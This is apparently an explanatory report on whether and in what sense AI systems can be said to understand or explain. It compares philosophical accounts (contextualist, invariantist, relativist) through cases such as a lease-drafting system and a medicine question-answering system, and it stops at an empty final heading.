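# Does an AI System Understand or Explain? How the Answer Depends on Context and Purpose

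## What is claimed when someone says an AI system understands or explains?

People who build, test and use artificial intelligence (AI) systems often say that a system understands something or explains something to someone. A company says that its model understands English, a school asks whether a tutoring program understands algebra, and a patient reports that a chatbot explained her diagnosis. In this report, an attribution is any such statement, and the target is whatever the system supposedly understands. People rely on attributions when they decide what to let a system do. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree about which attributions are true. Much of this disagreement remains even when they fully agree about what the systems can do, and some philosophers suspect that the truth of an attribution depends on the purpose behind it.

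*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case in which two programs predict how far a dropped object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP reads the answer from a table of past observations. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time, so two seconds gives about 20 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, which makes it somewhat less accurate. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. Two scientists accept all of this but disagree about which program understands falling objects better, so running the test again would not settle their disagreement. Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding because it scores higher. Dr Decode prefers EQUATION because the formula captures something about why objects fall as they do.

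The two scientists seem to hold different theories. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do, while on a model-based account it consists in what the system has inside, such as a representation of how the target works. But someone who cares only about performance might still side with Dr Decode, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, only EQUATION can answer when asked about a time that is missing from the table. The verdict also depends on which performances count, and someone who only ever needs the times in the table has some reason to judge this differently from someone who needs new ones.

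### The 2022 survey of language researchers

Real researchers have divided in a similar way. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people working in natural-language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. One question concerned language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to predict how a text continues. It asked whether "some generative model trained only on text" could, "given enough data and computational resources", come to "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. Respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer, and their average guess of 49% was close to the actual result.

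Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cited the result as a sign of a stark division. They reported 480 respondents, the number who finished the survey, but the percentages are based on the 327 of them who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field.

The statement was weak because it concerned a possible model rather than an existing one and required only a "non-trivial" sense of understanding, yet nearly half of respondents rejected it. Agreement rose to 67% for a model that also had access to something beyond text, such as images or sensor data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could in principle measure how well a model understands language, so some respondents must have believed that a model could learn to understand from text but that text-only tests could not measure how well it understood.

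The even split is harder to interpret. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined, because any definition would have begged the question for somebody, and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the field should use. Many respondents complained about this, though no more than 5% called the question ill-posed. The 51% figure therefore mixes opinions about models with opinions about what "understand" means. Two people with identical expectations of every future model could have answered differently, and the figures don't show how many did. The even split is also not very robust, since 61% of respondents in the United States agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, and Americans were heavily over-represented.

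The survey predates the release of ChatGPT. Models were already reaching near-ceiling scores on standard tests of language understanding before it was conducted, and by 2025 they performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Keller and Eisenmann recount this progress in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) and add that what it reveals about the models' cognition is still in dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a text from October, describes the field as "deeply divided" on whether models understand what they read and write. Both texts give impressions of opinion in the field, not new survey results. Still, if the dispute were mainly about capability, one would expect four years of rising capability to have reduced it more.

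People can agree on the facts about an AI system and still disagree about whether it understands. In Mitchell and Krakauer's example, a language model can use the word "tickle" correctly but has never felt a tickle, and both sides accept this. Those who deny that the model understands say it has learned the form of language without the meaning. This idea has roots in John Searle's Chinese Room, a story about a man who answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook but understands none of them. Opponents of this view reply that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text.

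Distinguishing kinds of understanding does not end the dispute over whether AI systems understand, because people still ask the question without specifying a kind, and they want the answer for a purpose. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), for example, separates "functional understanding", roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that people have. On this account, models have the functional kind and lack the human kind.

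Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a doctor who has consulted a model about a perplexing case and must decide whether to trust its diagnosis. A 95% score on a medical benchmark does not settle this, since the model may have reached it through shortcuts that fail on unusual patients. Nor does the model's record on similar cases, because which cases are similar depends on the disease she is trying to identify. She needs to know whether the model tracks how causes, symptoms and treatments are related. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this is a question about understanding, whatever word she uses. Their argument is persuasive for the doctor, but it leaves open whether a judge or a teacher needs the same distinction.

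### What a system might understand

Chen and colleagues put every question about machine understanding in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is a target. S might be a whole class of models, one trained model, that model with access to the internet, or the model together with the person prompting it. The choice of T is more fundamental, because understanding seems to be a different sort of thing for different targets.

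Understanding a language is competence with its words and sentences. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, mostly leave it to philosophers of language, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*. They are more interested in understanding a subject, such as politics or thermodynamics, which they usually take to mean grasping how its parts depend on one another. A student who has memorised facts from a textbook may know a great deal about a subject while understanding very little of it.

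Understanding why something happened is narrower, and it depends more on getting the facts right. Someone who blames an arsonist for a fire that faulty wiring caused does not understand why the house burned down, even if the story is coherent. This kind of understanding can also require little knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person who sees that her knee jostled the table understands why the coffee cup spilled, without needing any physics.

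Understanding people may be a special case. Thinkers from Giambattista Vico in the eighteenth century to R. G. Collingwood in the twentieth held that understanding a person involves reconstructing that person's point of view from within. On this view, a psychologist could correctly chart how all of Abraham Lincoln's beliefs, hopes and fears depended on one another and still not fully understand him. Critics answered that people who attempt this reconstruction too easily mistake their own concerns for the other person's. By Collingwood's standard, a therapy chatbot could predict a patient's every reply without understanding her. Its failure to reconstruct her point of view may matter much less if the critics are right.

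So evidence about whether a system understands one thing does not automatically apply to another. A high mark in a medical examination is relevant to whether a system understands medicine, but hardly relevant to whether it understands the patient.

### Who or what does the explaining

Much of the ambiguity in "explains" arises because its grammatical subject can be a fact, a representation (such as a graph, theory or model) or an agent. Suppose a teaspoon of salt settles at the bottom of a beaker of water and will not dissolve. Potochnik notes in *Scientific Explanation* that one can say the water's having reached its saturation point explains this, that a solubility graph explains it, or that a chemist explained it to her audience.

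The distinction comes from Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, who adds mental representations as another possible subject of "explain" but concedes that people would normally say "understand" there. Craver shows that the senses differ by trying to combine them. Jon, a lecturer, explains the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell. So does the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane. But "Jon and the flow of ions explain the action potential" is barely intelligible, because ions don't lecture and Jon doesn't produce the pulses in nerve cells generally. Jon can also fail in ways that ions cannot. He might teach his class a falsehood that they understand perfectly, give a flawless account that they can't follow, or speak well to students who aren't paying attention.

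People can use "explains" in all of these ways when they talk about AI systems. A chatbot can explain a diagnosis to a patient, as an agent would. A trained model can explain the variation in a set of measurements, as a theory would. The fact that a system's training data contained few older patients can explain why it misjudged one. Someone who hears only that "the AI explains the result" cannot tell which sense the speaker means.

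Philosophers also disagree about which use is basic. Craver takes the fact as basic. On his ontic view, explanations are facts in the world, including causes such as the flow of ions, whether or not anyone states them. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), writing about medical AI in *Explanatory pragmatism*, start from the agent. On their communicative view, explaining is first of all an act by which someone gives an audience understanding, so the audience and its needs matter from the start.

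### Words that shift with context

Philosophers of language call a word context-sensitive if its meaning stays the same but the claims people make with it change from one situation to the next. The clearest example is "I". If Ana and Ben each say "I am a doctor", they use the same sentence to make different claims, and hers may be true while his is false.

"Tall" depends on context in a subtler way. A tailor says that a man of 1.85 metres is tall, and a basketball coach says that he is not. They need not be contradicting each other, because the tailor is comparing him with customers and the coach with players, and neither has to state the comparison. The comparison comes from the context of the speaker, meaning the conversation in which someone makes the statement and the purposes at issue there, not from what the man himself wants.

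Perhaps the meaning of "understands" shifts in this way, and some philosophers include a purpose in their definition of understanding. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode might then both be right, but at most one of them is if the meaning does not shift.

The comparison with "tall" does not cover every dispute about understanding. The tailor and the coach draw the line for "tall" in different places, but they will agree about which of two men is taller. The two scientists, however, disagree about which program understands more deeply. A movable line could account for disputes over whether a system understands. To account for the scientists' dispute, context would have to change what people are measuring, and not only how much of it they require. Morales Carbonell defends a theory of this more radical kind in *Understanding Attribution*.

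A sentence can also be true and still be the wrong thing to say. *Agentic Large Language Models* has an example, which it uses for a different point. Someone praises a colleague only for always being on time, and listeners infer that there was nothing better to report. If the colleague is both punctual and brilliant, the remark is true but unfair to him.

Suppose a hospital asks a vendor whether a system understands drug interactions. The vendor says yes, knowing that the system handles common pairs of drugs but fails on rare combinations. The answer may be false because so much depends on it in this conversation, or it may be true but badly misleading. Either way, the vendor should not have given it, so the feeling that the answer was wrong doesn't support one diagnosis over the other. Theorists can also shift between asking whether an attribution of understanding is true and asking whether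 it is appropriate. Morales Carbonell begins by asking when "S understands X" is true, then states the candidate theories as conditions under which it is appropriate to attribute understanding to S. Without an argument linking the two questions, an answer to one does not answer the other.

### Where a purpose could enter

When someone says "this system understands diabetes", their purpose might determine which aspect of diabetes they mean. A laboratory researcher probably means the biology of the disease, a nurse its daily management, and a patient perhaps what it is like to live with. Nothing very surprising follows from this, since the speaker can always specify the aspect, and even someone who thinks "understands" has one fixed truth condition can accept that the aspect varies with purpose.

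A purpose might also set the standard for understanding. The philosopher Catherine Elgin describes a second-grader who believes that human beings descended from apes. Strictly, humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor, but the child has some grasp of evolution. A parent might well say that she understands it, while a university examiner would not say so of a candidate who knew no more. The subject is the same in both cases, but the examiner's standard is higher. It is much less obvious here whether the truth of the claim changes or only what the parent and the examiner are prepared to say.

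Whether a system explains something can also depend on the audience. If a system prints out its reasons for raising a patient's insulin dose, an engineer may find the printout clear while the patient finds it baffling. On the communicative view, the system has explained the dose to the engineer but not to the patient. A defender of the ontic view can say that whether the printout explains the dose depends on whether it describes the causes correctly, and that the patient's confusion is a separate problem.

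In each case, the purpose could be the speaker's, the designer's, or that of the person affected by the result. Chen and colleagues suggest that ability-based accounts suit systems that serve as tools, and model-based accounts suit systems that people study in order to learn something from them. Someone could follow this advice about which account to use and still hold that the unqualified claim "it understands" is true under a single condition, which stays the same whatever the system is used for.

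This raises three questions. Do the purposes of the people who make an attribution affect whether it is true, or only whether it is suitable? What do the rival theories of explanation imply about whether an AI system, or anyone speaking about one, has explained something? How should someone word a claim of understanding or explanation so that a test could show it to be false?

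## How could the truth of "it understands" depend on a purpose?

Nyrup and Robinson argue that what people claim with "understands" depends on a purpose. In their example, Mo says that he understands how his fridge works, and in an ordinary conversation he may mean only that he can use it to keep food fresh. When the fridge breaks, he says that he doesn't understand it. He seems to be right both times, even though he has forgotten nothing. On their account, the purpose has changed from keeping food fresh to repairing the fridge.

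The relevant purpose is the speaker's. Jill may not want to repair Mo's fridge, but what Mo says about her is true as long as she could repair it, because he is the one who wants it working. The same reasoning would therefore apply to an AI system even if it had no purposes of its own.

This position is a form of contextualism, the view that the meaning of "understands" depends on context, as that of "tall" does, so the same attribution can be true in one conversation and false in another. Contextualists don't think that Mo's grasp of the fridge changes with the conversation, or that a purpose makes whatever the speaker likes true. Even after Mo has made repair the issue, he can still be wrong about Jill.

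### Why think that a purpose matters?

Nyrup and Robinson start from the difference between understanding a subject and memorising a textbook about it, which they say is the ability to draw inferences. Someone who understands computers can work out, for instance, that one stopped because its hard disk failed. But nobody can draw every possible inference about computers, or is expected to. A speaker who says that someone understands computers must therefore have particular inferences in mind, and the purpose of the conversation is an obvious way to select them.

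Degrees of understanding also suggest that the truth of "it understands" depends on a purpose. People understand things more or less well, but they also make yes-or-no attributions, such as "she understands mathematics". Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context‑Sensitivity to Interests*, borrows a case from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld about a student who scored 4 out of 5 on an advanced school calculus exam. A firm choosing a summer intern would say she understands mathematics. A committee choosing a professor would say she doesn't, and a university department considering her as a student might not know what to say. An invariantist, who thinks that one fixed condition decides the truth of an attribution in every conversation, has to say that the firm or the committee is wrong, or that they are not talking about the same thing.

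In another of Søndergaard's examples, your computer has broken down, and you call Ned, a technician, because he understands computers better than Ted, a software developer. The next day your company wants to develop an app, and you say that no one understands computers better than Ted. If you are right both times, the purpose affects comparisons too, as it would have to in the dispute between Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode. But "computers" may mean hardware on the first day and software on the second, and an invariantist can accept that the target changes.

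That reply works less well against an example from Bachmann's *The Epistemology of Understanding* (2020). Martin is walking on a beach with his daughter Paula, who asks whether he understands why the tides happen. He says yes and tells her about the moon's pull, the two bulges of water and the earth's rotation. In the pub that evening, his friend Hank, a physicist, mentions the sun's part in the tides and the way tidal forces slow the earth's rotation. Martin knew none of this, and he says he doesn't understand the tides after all. The subject is the same in both conversations. Bachmann argues that Martin was right both times, because he has learned only that his understanding is limited, not that he told Paula anything false. He could still answer her questions, but not Hank's. The words "after all" are awkward for this reading, though, because Martin sounds as if he is taking back what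 he said on the beach, which Bachmann holds was true.

People may also have a reason to use a word that works this way. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2016) argue that people demand deeper explanations to say that someone "understands why" something happens than to say that the person "knows why". They link this to people's interest in finding experts worth consulting. Which expert is worth consulting depends on what one needs to find out, so whether a word for picking out experts applies could well depend on the purpose too. This is only indirect support for contextualism, because a word with a single high standard would also help people find experts.

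### From representations to knowledge, and back to usefulness

The fridge example leaves open how reliably Jill must be able to make repairs, and what has to be going on in her head. Wilkenfeld answered both questions with a definition in *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013). On his account, when someone says in a particular context that a thinker understands an object, the statement is true if and only if:

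- the thinker has a mental representation of the object;
- the thinker could make small changes to it, in the hypothetical situations that matter in that context, and so arrive at a new representation of the object;
- having this new representation makes it possible to draw inferences about the object, or to manipulate it, effectively enough by the standards of the context.

The first condition is easy to meet, because Wilkenfeld counts as a representation any computational structure that has content and can be mentally transformed by the thinker. It need not be a theory. The second excludes people who can only repeat what they have memorised, because someone who understands must at least be able to correct small mistakes or apply the representation to new cases. These changes happen in the mind, so an astronomer can understand a star without being able to move it. A purpose can make a difference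 mainly through the third condition, which connects understanding with practice.

Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, objects that this account is too permissive. He imagines someone who makes up a detailed story in which the Indian elephant evolved from pygmy elephants living at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. She can alter the story, correct slips in it and draw any number of inferences from it, but inventing it has not helped her understand how elephants evolved. Wilkenfeld could perhaps answer that her inferences are not effective by the standards of biologists. Kelp blocks this answer by supposing that the story is true by an incredible coincidence. Her inferences would then succeed, but it still seems that she has only made something up.

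Kelp therefore builds his account on knowledge. Someone has maximal understanding of a phenomenon if she knows everything about it, including how it relates to other things, and her knowledge is as well-connected as it can be. To show why the connections matter, he describes a person who learns four facts about a piece of litmus paper: a sample turned it red, acids and only acids do this, the sample is acidic, and the sample's acidity turned the paper red. She heard each fact from a different person in a different language. She speaks all four languages but has not yet put the facts together, so she understands little even though she knows a good deal. Her knowledge becomes well-connected when she bases some beliefs on others in a way that matches how the facts support and explain each other.

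Degrees of understanding then depend on how close someone comes to this maximum. Kelp ties outright claims of understanding to a task. "S understands P" is true in a context if and only if S is close enough to the maximum to be sufficiently likely to succeed at any task about P that the context sets, assuming that S also has the skills for it and uses them in favourable conditions. When people are talking about small children, the task may be as easy as a simple multiple-choice quiz. Context changes only how close S must come to the maximum, which itself stays fixed, and this is why Morales Carbonell classes theories of this kind as a flexible invariantism rather than full contextualism.

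The assumption about skills is meant to protect people who know a subject but cannot show it. A dyslexic student may fail every task teachers normally set and still understand the material. Kelp also imagines a being that knows everything but is completely passive and cannot even draw an inference. He thinks it understands everything, because it lacks skill rather than knowledge. Søndergaard doubts that we can learn much about ourselves from such a being. People can store only so much information, so being able to work out more when they need it is a large part of what makes their understanding good.

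Bachmann complains that Kelp never says whose context sets the task, and he makes it the speaker's. He takes his inspiration from a theory of knowledge on which someone who knows a thing must be able to rule out the alternatives that are relevant in a conversation, but not every conceivable one. Likewise, someone who understands a thing must be able to solve the relevant problems about it. Bachmann calls this person a competent problem solver. A speaker who says "S understands why p" says something true if and only if:

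- S knows a number of facts about p;
- S knows some of the ways in which these facts depend on one another;
- on the basis of this knowledge, S can correctly solve every problem that the speaker considers relevant, in a way that suits the speaker.

Bachmann applies the same conditions to understanding a whole subject. Harder problems require S to know more, but the speaker cannot waive the requirement of knowledge altogether. Suppose a speaker in a hurry gets a correct solution from a man who is only repeating words he heard elsewhere and does not grasp. She may say that he understands the problem and not care what else he knows. Bachmann thinks her statement is false, and that she would withdraw it if she found out how he got the solution. The speaker's interests determine which problems count, but not whether the solutions are correct or where they came from.

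Søndergaard agrees that purposes matter but judges understanding by usability alone, with no separate requirement of truth or knowledge. On his account, a person understands something to the extent that she can use a representation of it to satisfy the interests at issue, which may be intellectual as well as practical. Usability has three parts: manageability (how easily she can use the representation), reliability (how likely she is to succeed at a given type of task), and scope (how many types of task she can do). He values accuracy only because accurate representations usually make people more reliable at more tasks.

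She does need a representation, however. A student who gets full marks by copying from a neighbour does not understand the subject, and would fail if the neighbour were absent. Søndergaard also differs from the others in holding that the interests that count are those of whoever is assessing the attribution, which strictly makes him a relativist and not a contextualist. He offers a way to judge how well someone understands, but does not say how well they must understand to earn a plain "yes".

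### Truth, belief and the role of the context

EQUATION's formula for falling objects is strictly false because it ignores air resistance. On Søndergaard's account, this does not rule out understanding, provided someone needs only rough times for dense objects. Wilkenfeld's 2013 definition does not require truth either. Kelp cannot count the formula itself as knowledge, but he can count knowing that it is roughly right for a falling stone, which may be enough for the task. Bachmann requires correct solutions and thinks the vast majority of what a person accepts about the subject must be true, which leaves some room for error.

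All of them can allow useful simplifications, but they differ more sharply over theories that are false at the core. Wilkenfeld came to think that usefulness was not enough, and *Muddy understanding* (Wilkenfeld 2017) treats accuracy as a separate respect in which understanding can be better or worse. He points out that Copernicus's sun-centred theory at first gave less accurate predictions than the older earth-centred astronomy. If understanding were only about what people could do with a theory, the older astronomers would have understood the planets better. Søndergaard is prepared to say that they did, and that Copernicus's theory was a temporary setback that brought benefits later. Readers who find this hard to accept probably think understanding requires more than usefulness.

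Kelp and Bachmann require knowledge, and most philosophers hold that knowing something requires believing it. Kelp says his account would keep its advantages over its rivals if it required justified belief instead of knowledge. That change could relax the requirement of truth but would still require belief. Wilkenfeld and Søndergaard require only a representation. Søndergaard accepts even an imaginative simulation, such as when someone works out why his wife is angry by imagining himself in her position.

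The context also plays a different role in each account. In Kelp's, it sets a task, and the only standard is that success be likely enough. Wilkenfeld's definition specifies no task, but the context supplies a standard of effectiveness and determines which hypothetical situations matter. Bachmann's account includes both a set of problems and a requirement that the solutions suit the speaker, while Søndergaard starts from interests, weights them differently and derives the tasks from them. Whether something counts as a task or a standard depends partly on how it is described. We could say that Paula and Hank set Martin the same task, explaining the tides, and hold him to different standards, or equally that answering a child and answering a physicist are two tasks.

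### A system that drafts contracts

Suppose a company sells an AI system that drafts leases. Given a client's instructions, it writes leases that experienced lawyers approve with few corrections. It relies on an internal representation of the kinds of clause and of which clauses require which others, rather than on stored templates. When a lease allows the tenant to leave early, for example, the system adds a notice period. But it cannot say what would happen if someone changed a clause. When asked what a tenant would lose if the notice period were six months instead of three, it does no better than guessing, even when it only has to choose one of four answers.

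Three people consider whether the statement "It understands leases" is true of an AI system. A client who owns a café needs a sound lease by Friday. A litigator preparing for a trial needs to know what the parties would owe each other if the court struck out a clause. A law teacher wants to know whether the system understands leases as well as her students must to pass her exam. Half of the exam is on what is missing from a faulty lease, and the other half is on what various changes to a lease would do. Students have to pass both halves. The system does very well in the first half and fails the second.

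| Account | Client | Litigator | Law teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkenfeld (2013) | True | False | False |
| Kelp | True, if the system has knowledge | False | False |
| Bachmann | True, if it has knowledge and this includes enough about how clauses depend on one another | False | False |
| Søndergaard | Understands to a high degree | Understands to a low degree | Somewhere between the two |

The client's case is the easiest for Wilkenfeld, because the system has a representation of leases, adapts it to new instructions and produces what she needs. Kelp would agree if he counted what the system has as knowledge. For Bachmann, the answer depends on how much his second condition demands. He requires knowledge of at least one dependency, and the system has at least the information that a right to leave early calls for a notice period. But he also adopts the philosopher Stephen Grimm's idea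 that grasping something includes being able to anticipate how some of its parts would behave if others were different. The system can do this for the wording of a lease but not for its effects. If grasping a lease means grasping its effects, the client's statement is false even if her lease is good.

The litigator's purpose requires what the system lacks, so on the first three accounts the statement is false when he makes it. On Kelp's definition, it would be true if the system had the relevant information and merely lacked the skill to put it into words, like the dyslexic student, but the system's failure on the four-option questions makes this unlikely. Søndergaard would say that the system understands leases to a low degree rather than not at all, because he gives some weight to interests that are not immediately at issue. For the same reason, he thinks that Ned still has some understanding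 of computers when the job is to develop an app. He would also rate the system's understanding a little lower in the client's case, since she presumably has some interest in what would happen in a dispute.

The truth of the teacher's statement can depend on how the task is described. If the task is to pass both halves of the exam, the system fails and her statement is false. If she required only a pass mark overall, high marks in the first half might be enough, and her statement could be true on Kelp's definition. It would still be false on Bachmann's definition if the teacher considered every exam question a relevant problem. Kelp's definition requires a task but has no rule for where one task ends and another begins, so anyone using it has to specify the task.

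False but useful representations can matter here too. Suppose the system treats every clause as enforceable exactly as written. This is false, since courts refuse to enforce some penalty clauses, but it does no harm while the system handles only standard clauses. On Wilkenfeld and Søndergaard's account, the client's result stays the same. Kelp would not count the false assumption toward the system's understanding, but its other representations might still be enough for the client's task.

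On a contextualist account, the client who says "it understands leases" and the litigator who says "it doesn't" do not contradict each other. But a statement can mislead people when it is carried from one conversation into another. If the litigator relies on the client's system at trial because he heard that it understands leases, he is making a mistake, since that sentence was true when she said it but would be false if he said it.

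### Fitting the definitions to a machine

All four definitions are about people, and a machine may have no beliefs. Someone who thinks belief is essential to understanding will say that a definition without it defines something other than understanding. Anyone who wants to leave the matter open has to change a different part of each definition.

In Wilkenfeld's account of understanding, "system" can replace "thinker" and "internal" can replace "mental". This is a small change because he requires little of a representation, but the representation must still have content. It must be about leases, not merely accompany text that looks like a lease. Engineers could look for evidence of this by removing the part of the system that seems to stand for a right to leave early, which should also make the notice period disappear from the draft.

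Kelp's definition needs more work, and replacing knowledge with justified belief doesn't help, because justified belief is still belief. The definition could instead refer to accurate information that the system can use and that it acquired reliably. The reliability condition is needed to exclude the elephant story that happens to be true. The definition also needs a replacement for believing one thing on the basis of another. A machine might store the facts that acids turn litmus paper red and that a certain sample is acidic but never combine them, like the listener with her four languages. Its information is well-connected only if some pieces affect what it does with others. A tester could correct one fact and check whether the conclusions that depend on it also change.

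The assumption about skills is riskier for machines than for a dyslexic student, because people have independent evidence about which skill the student lacks. When a machine fails, it is often unclear whether it lacks information or skill, so a vendor could blame every failure on missing skill. To prevent this, whoever applies Kelp's definition should say before the test which skills they will take for granted.

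Knowledge needs the same replacement in Bachmann's first two conditions. His third says that the solutions must rest on that knowledge. His example of the man who repeats a solution must be applied carefully here, because a language model gets almost everything from what other people have written. If that origin disqualified the model, nothing it learned from text could count. The model should instead be disqualified when it passes on an answer without using any information about how the facts depend on one another.

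Søndergaard's account needs the least change, because it requires no beliefs and the interests belong to the person making the assessment. He introduced manageability with limited human minds in view, but for a machine it could mean the time and computing power needed to use its representation. It is harder to decide where the system ends. If the lease-drafting system looks up every clause in an online library, it might resemble the student who copies from a neighbour, or the library might be part of the system. If the café owner's version always comes with the library, she has little reason to care what it could do alone. A law firm that wants to run the system offline should test it without the library.

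## Does the purpose change what is true, or only what is worth saying?

The café owner says that the drafting system understands leases, and the litigator says that it doesn't. Contextualists think both statements can be true. Invariantists think only one is true, though they can agree that the owner was right to recommend the system to other café owners and that the litigator was right to warn his colleagues about it. On their view, the purpose of a conversation affects only what is worth saying in it.

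*Large Language Models* (2023) replaces the question of whether language models have "real" understanding with the question of when it is reasonable for people to think of them as having it, given the models' behavior and their role in society. But a reasonable belief can still be false. If a sales contract states that a system understands leases, a court may have to decide whether the statement was true, not only whether the seller had good reason to make it.

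### From a fixed condition to a moving threshold

Morales Carbonell orders the possible theories by how large a role they give context. In the simplest theory, the same condition for understanding applies in every context. If the condition is grasping the target, then anyone who grasps leases understands them, regardless of who is speaking or what the speaker needs. This leaves no room for degrees. A theorist could add them by scoring how well someone meets the condition. It is more natural to require a minimum score for understanding, because if any score above zero were enough, a person with the faintest grasp of leases would understand them. A system that falls short of the minimum can still come closer to it than another.

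In these theories the threshold is the same in every context, whatever anyone's purpose. In Kelp's theory the context changes the threshold but not what is being measured, since a harder task requires someone to come closer to the same ideal.

It then matters whose context moves the threshold. Morales Carbonell says that for an invariantist it can only be the context of the subject, the person or system that supposedly understands. Bachmann says it is the speaker's context. Suppose the litigator says that the system doesn't understand leases while it is drafting the café's lease. If the subject's context sets the threshold, he is wrong, because what counts is the job the system is doing. If his own context sets it, he is right, because he would need much more from the system at a trial.

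A theory can be invariantist even if its threshold varies with the subject's situation, because whether a claim is true still depends on the same condition, doing well enough for the job at hand, no matter who is speaking. If the threshold varies with the speaker's situation, the theory is contextualist, although Morales Carbonell reserves that word for theories in which context changes more than a threshold.

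### How weights can reverse a verdict

A context can also change the verdict while the threshold stays where it is. Morales Carbonell illustrates this with a theory on which understanding is grasp, and grasp has two dimensions. Scope is how much of the target someone grasps, and intensity is how firmly they grasp it. Understanding more is a matter of scope alone. Understanding better depends on both, so it also depends on how much each of them counts. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

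overall score = (weight of scope × scope) + (weight of firmness × firmness)

Suppose an AI system answers questions about medicines. It scores 0.9 out of 1 for scope, because it covers nearly every drug in use, and 0.5 for firmness, because its answers often change when someone rewords the question. The threshold for saying that it understands medicines is 0.7. Scope matters more for a telephone helpline that takes questions about any drug, so it gets a weight of 0.8 there. Firmness matters more on a hospital ward where staff will act on each answer, so scope gets a weight of 0.2.

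- For the helpline, the score is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82, and the system passes.
- For the ward, the score is (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 + 0.40 = 0.58, and the system fails.

The system passes whenever scope has at least half the weight, since equal weights give exactly 0.70.

Weights can also reverse a comparison, which a moving threshold cannot do. Suppose another system scores 0.4 for scope and 0.9 for firmness. Its overall score is 0.50 under the helpline's weights and 0.80 under the ward's. Helpline staff can then truly say that the broad system understands medicines better, and ward staff can truly say that the firm one does. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode could both be right about falling objects only if something like this were happening. A theory that Wilkenfeld proposed in 2015 and replaced in 2018 also has this form, because it makes the weight of accuracy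 relative to intelligibility depend on context.

The weighted sums let a strength on one dimension make up for a weakness on another. If a system instead needed at least 0.7 on each dimension, both systems would fail in both places, whatever the weights. Morales Carbonell's framework allows both separate thresholds and weighted sums. So anyone who uses weights to show that a purpose changes what is true has to argue that such trade-offs are legitimate. A doctor on the ward could reasonably deny this, because for her, knowing about many more drugs may not make up for giving answers that change with the wording.

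### When the context selects the condition

The same things count on the helpline and on the ward, but Morales Carbonell thinks that the speaker's context can also change which things count. In his example, one context requires only accurate judgement and another also requires coherence. He finds a precedent in Henk de Regt's theory of scientific understanding, on which scientists understand a phenomenon only if they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. Intelligibility depends on their tools and skills, so a theory that needs heavy computation may be intelligible only to scientists who have computers.

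An invariantist could imitate this by measuring accuracy and coherence everywhere and giving coherence a weight of zero where it doesn't matter. Morales Carbonell objects that the invariantist's list would have to include everything that could ever matter, and that people can't know their list is complete because they keep finding new ways to pursue their intellectual goals. This objection has some force for AI, since a test for machines might well depend on something that nobody had needed to check in people. But an invariantist can reply that the testers have found a new sign of the same condition. And if the invariantist's single rule takes the context as an input and uses it to determine what to measure, Morales Carbonell concedes that the two theories differ only in terminology.

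His approach offers an explanation of why philosophers have proposed so many requirements for understanding, including truth, knowledge and coherence. Each may be characteristic of certain kinds of task without being part of understanding itself. But this flexibility also makes the theory hard to refute. Unless a defender has to identify the task beforehand, he can answer any counterexample by saying that it belongs to a different task.

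### When the assessor's context counts

Relativists about knowledge hold that the truth of a knowledge claim depends on the context of whoever is assessing it, who may be neither the subject nor the speaker. In *The Assessment Sensitivity of Knowledge Attributions*, MacFarlane (2004) argues that each of the standard views about "knows" needs special pleading to explain some facts about how the word is used. In *Relativism and Knowledge Attributions* (2009), he agrees with invariantists that "know" expresses the same relation in every context, but holds that the truth of a knowledge claim depends on things such as what is at stake for the person assessing it.

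If relativism were also true of "understands", it could make sense of Martin's remark in the pub that he didn't understand the tides "after all". For a relativist, his earlier claim was true when he assessed it on the beach and is false when he assesses it in the pub, so he is right to withdraw it. A contextualist has to say that he has nothing to withdraw. The disadvantage of relativism is that nobody can say whether he told his daughter the truth without adding who is judging.

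Morales Carbonell combines relativism with a context that selects the condition. He calls the result the Task-Based Model, where a task is an activity with some intellectual value, such as answering a question. It works in three steps:

- the subject's context selects what to measure about the subject;
- the subject's and the assessor's contexts together select how to evaluate the measurement;
- the assessor's context sets the threshold.

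The assessor's standard has to suit the task the subject was engaged in. Morales Carbonell wants assessors' contexts to count mainly because of cases like art, where two critics may understand a painting in incompatible ways without either being wrong. Critics may even be trying to see a well-known painting differently from everyone else. In science he expects people to converge, and if two scientists reach different solutions, at least one has made a mistake. So if Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode are engaged in the same scientific task, even this very flexible model does not make both of them right.

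The model is harder to apply to an AI system than to a person. An assessor can often ask a person what she was trying to do, and otherwise has to guess from the traces of her activity. The guess can change the verdict on whether she understands. Morales Carbonell quotes the philosopher Hasok Chang, who says that following an algorithm gives relevant understanding to someone whose goal is to derive a prediction, but not to someone who wants to visualise what is going on. The lease-drafting system's task could be to produce text that resembles existing leases, to produce drafts that lawyers approve, or to protect the client. Each task calls for a different measurement, and the model does not determine which one is the system's own.

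### Can people mislead without saying anything false?

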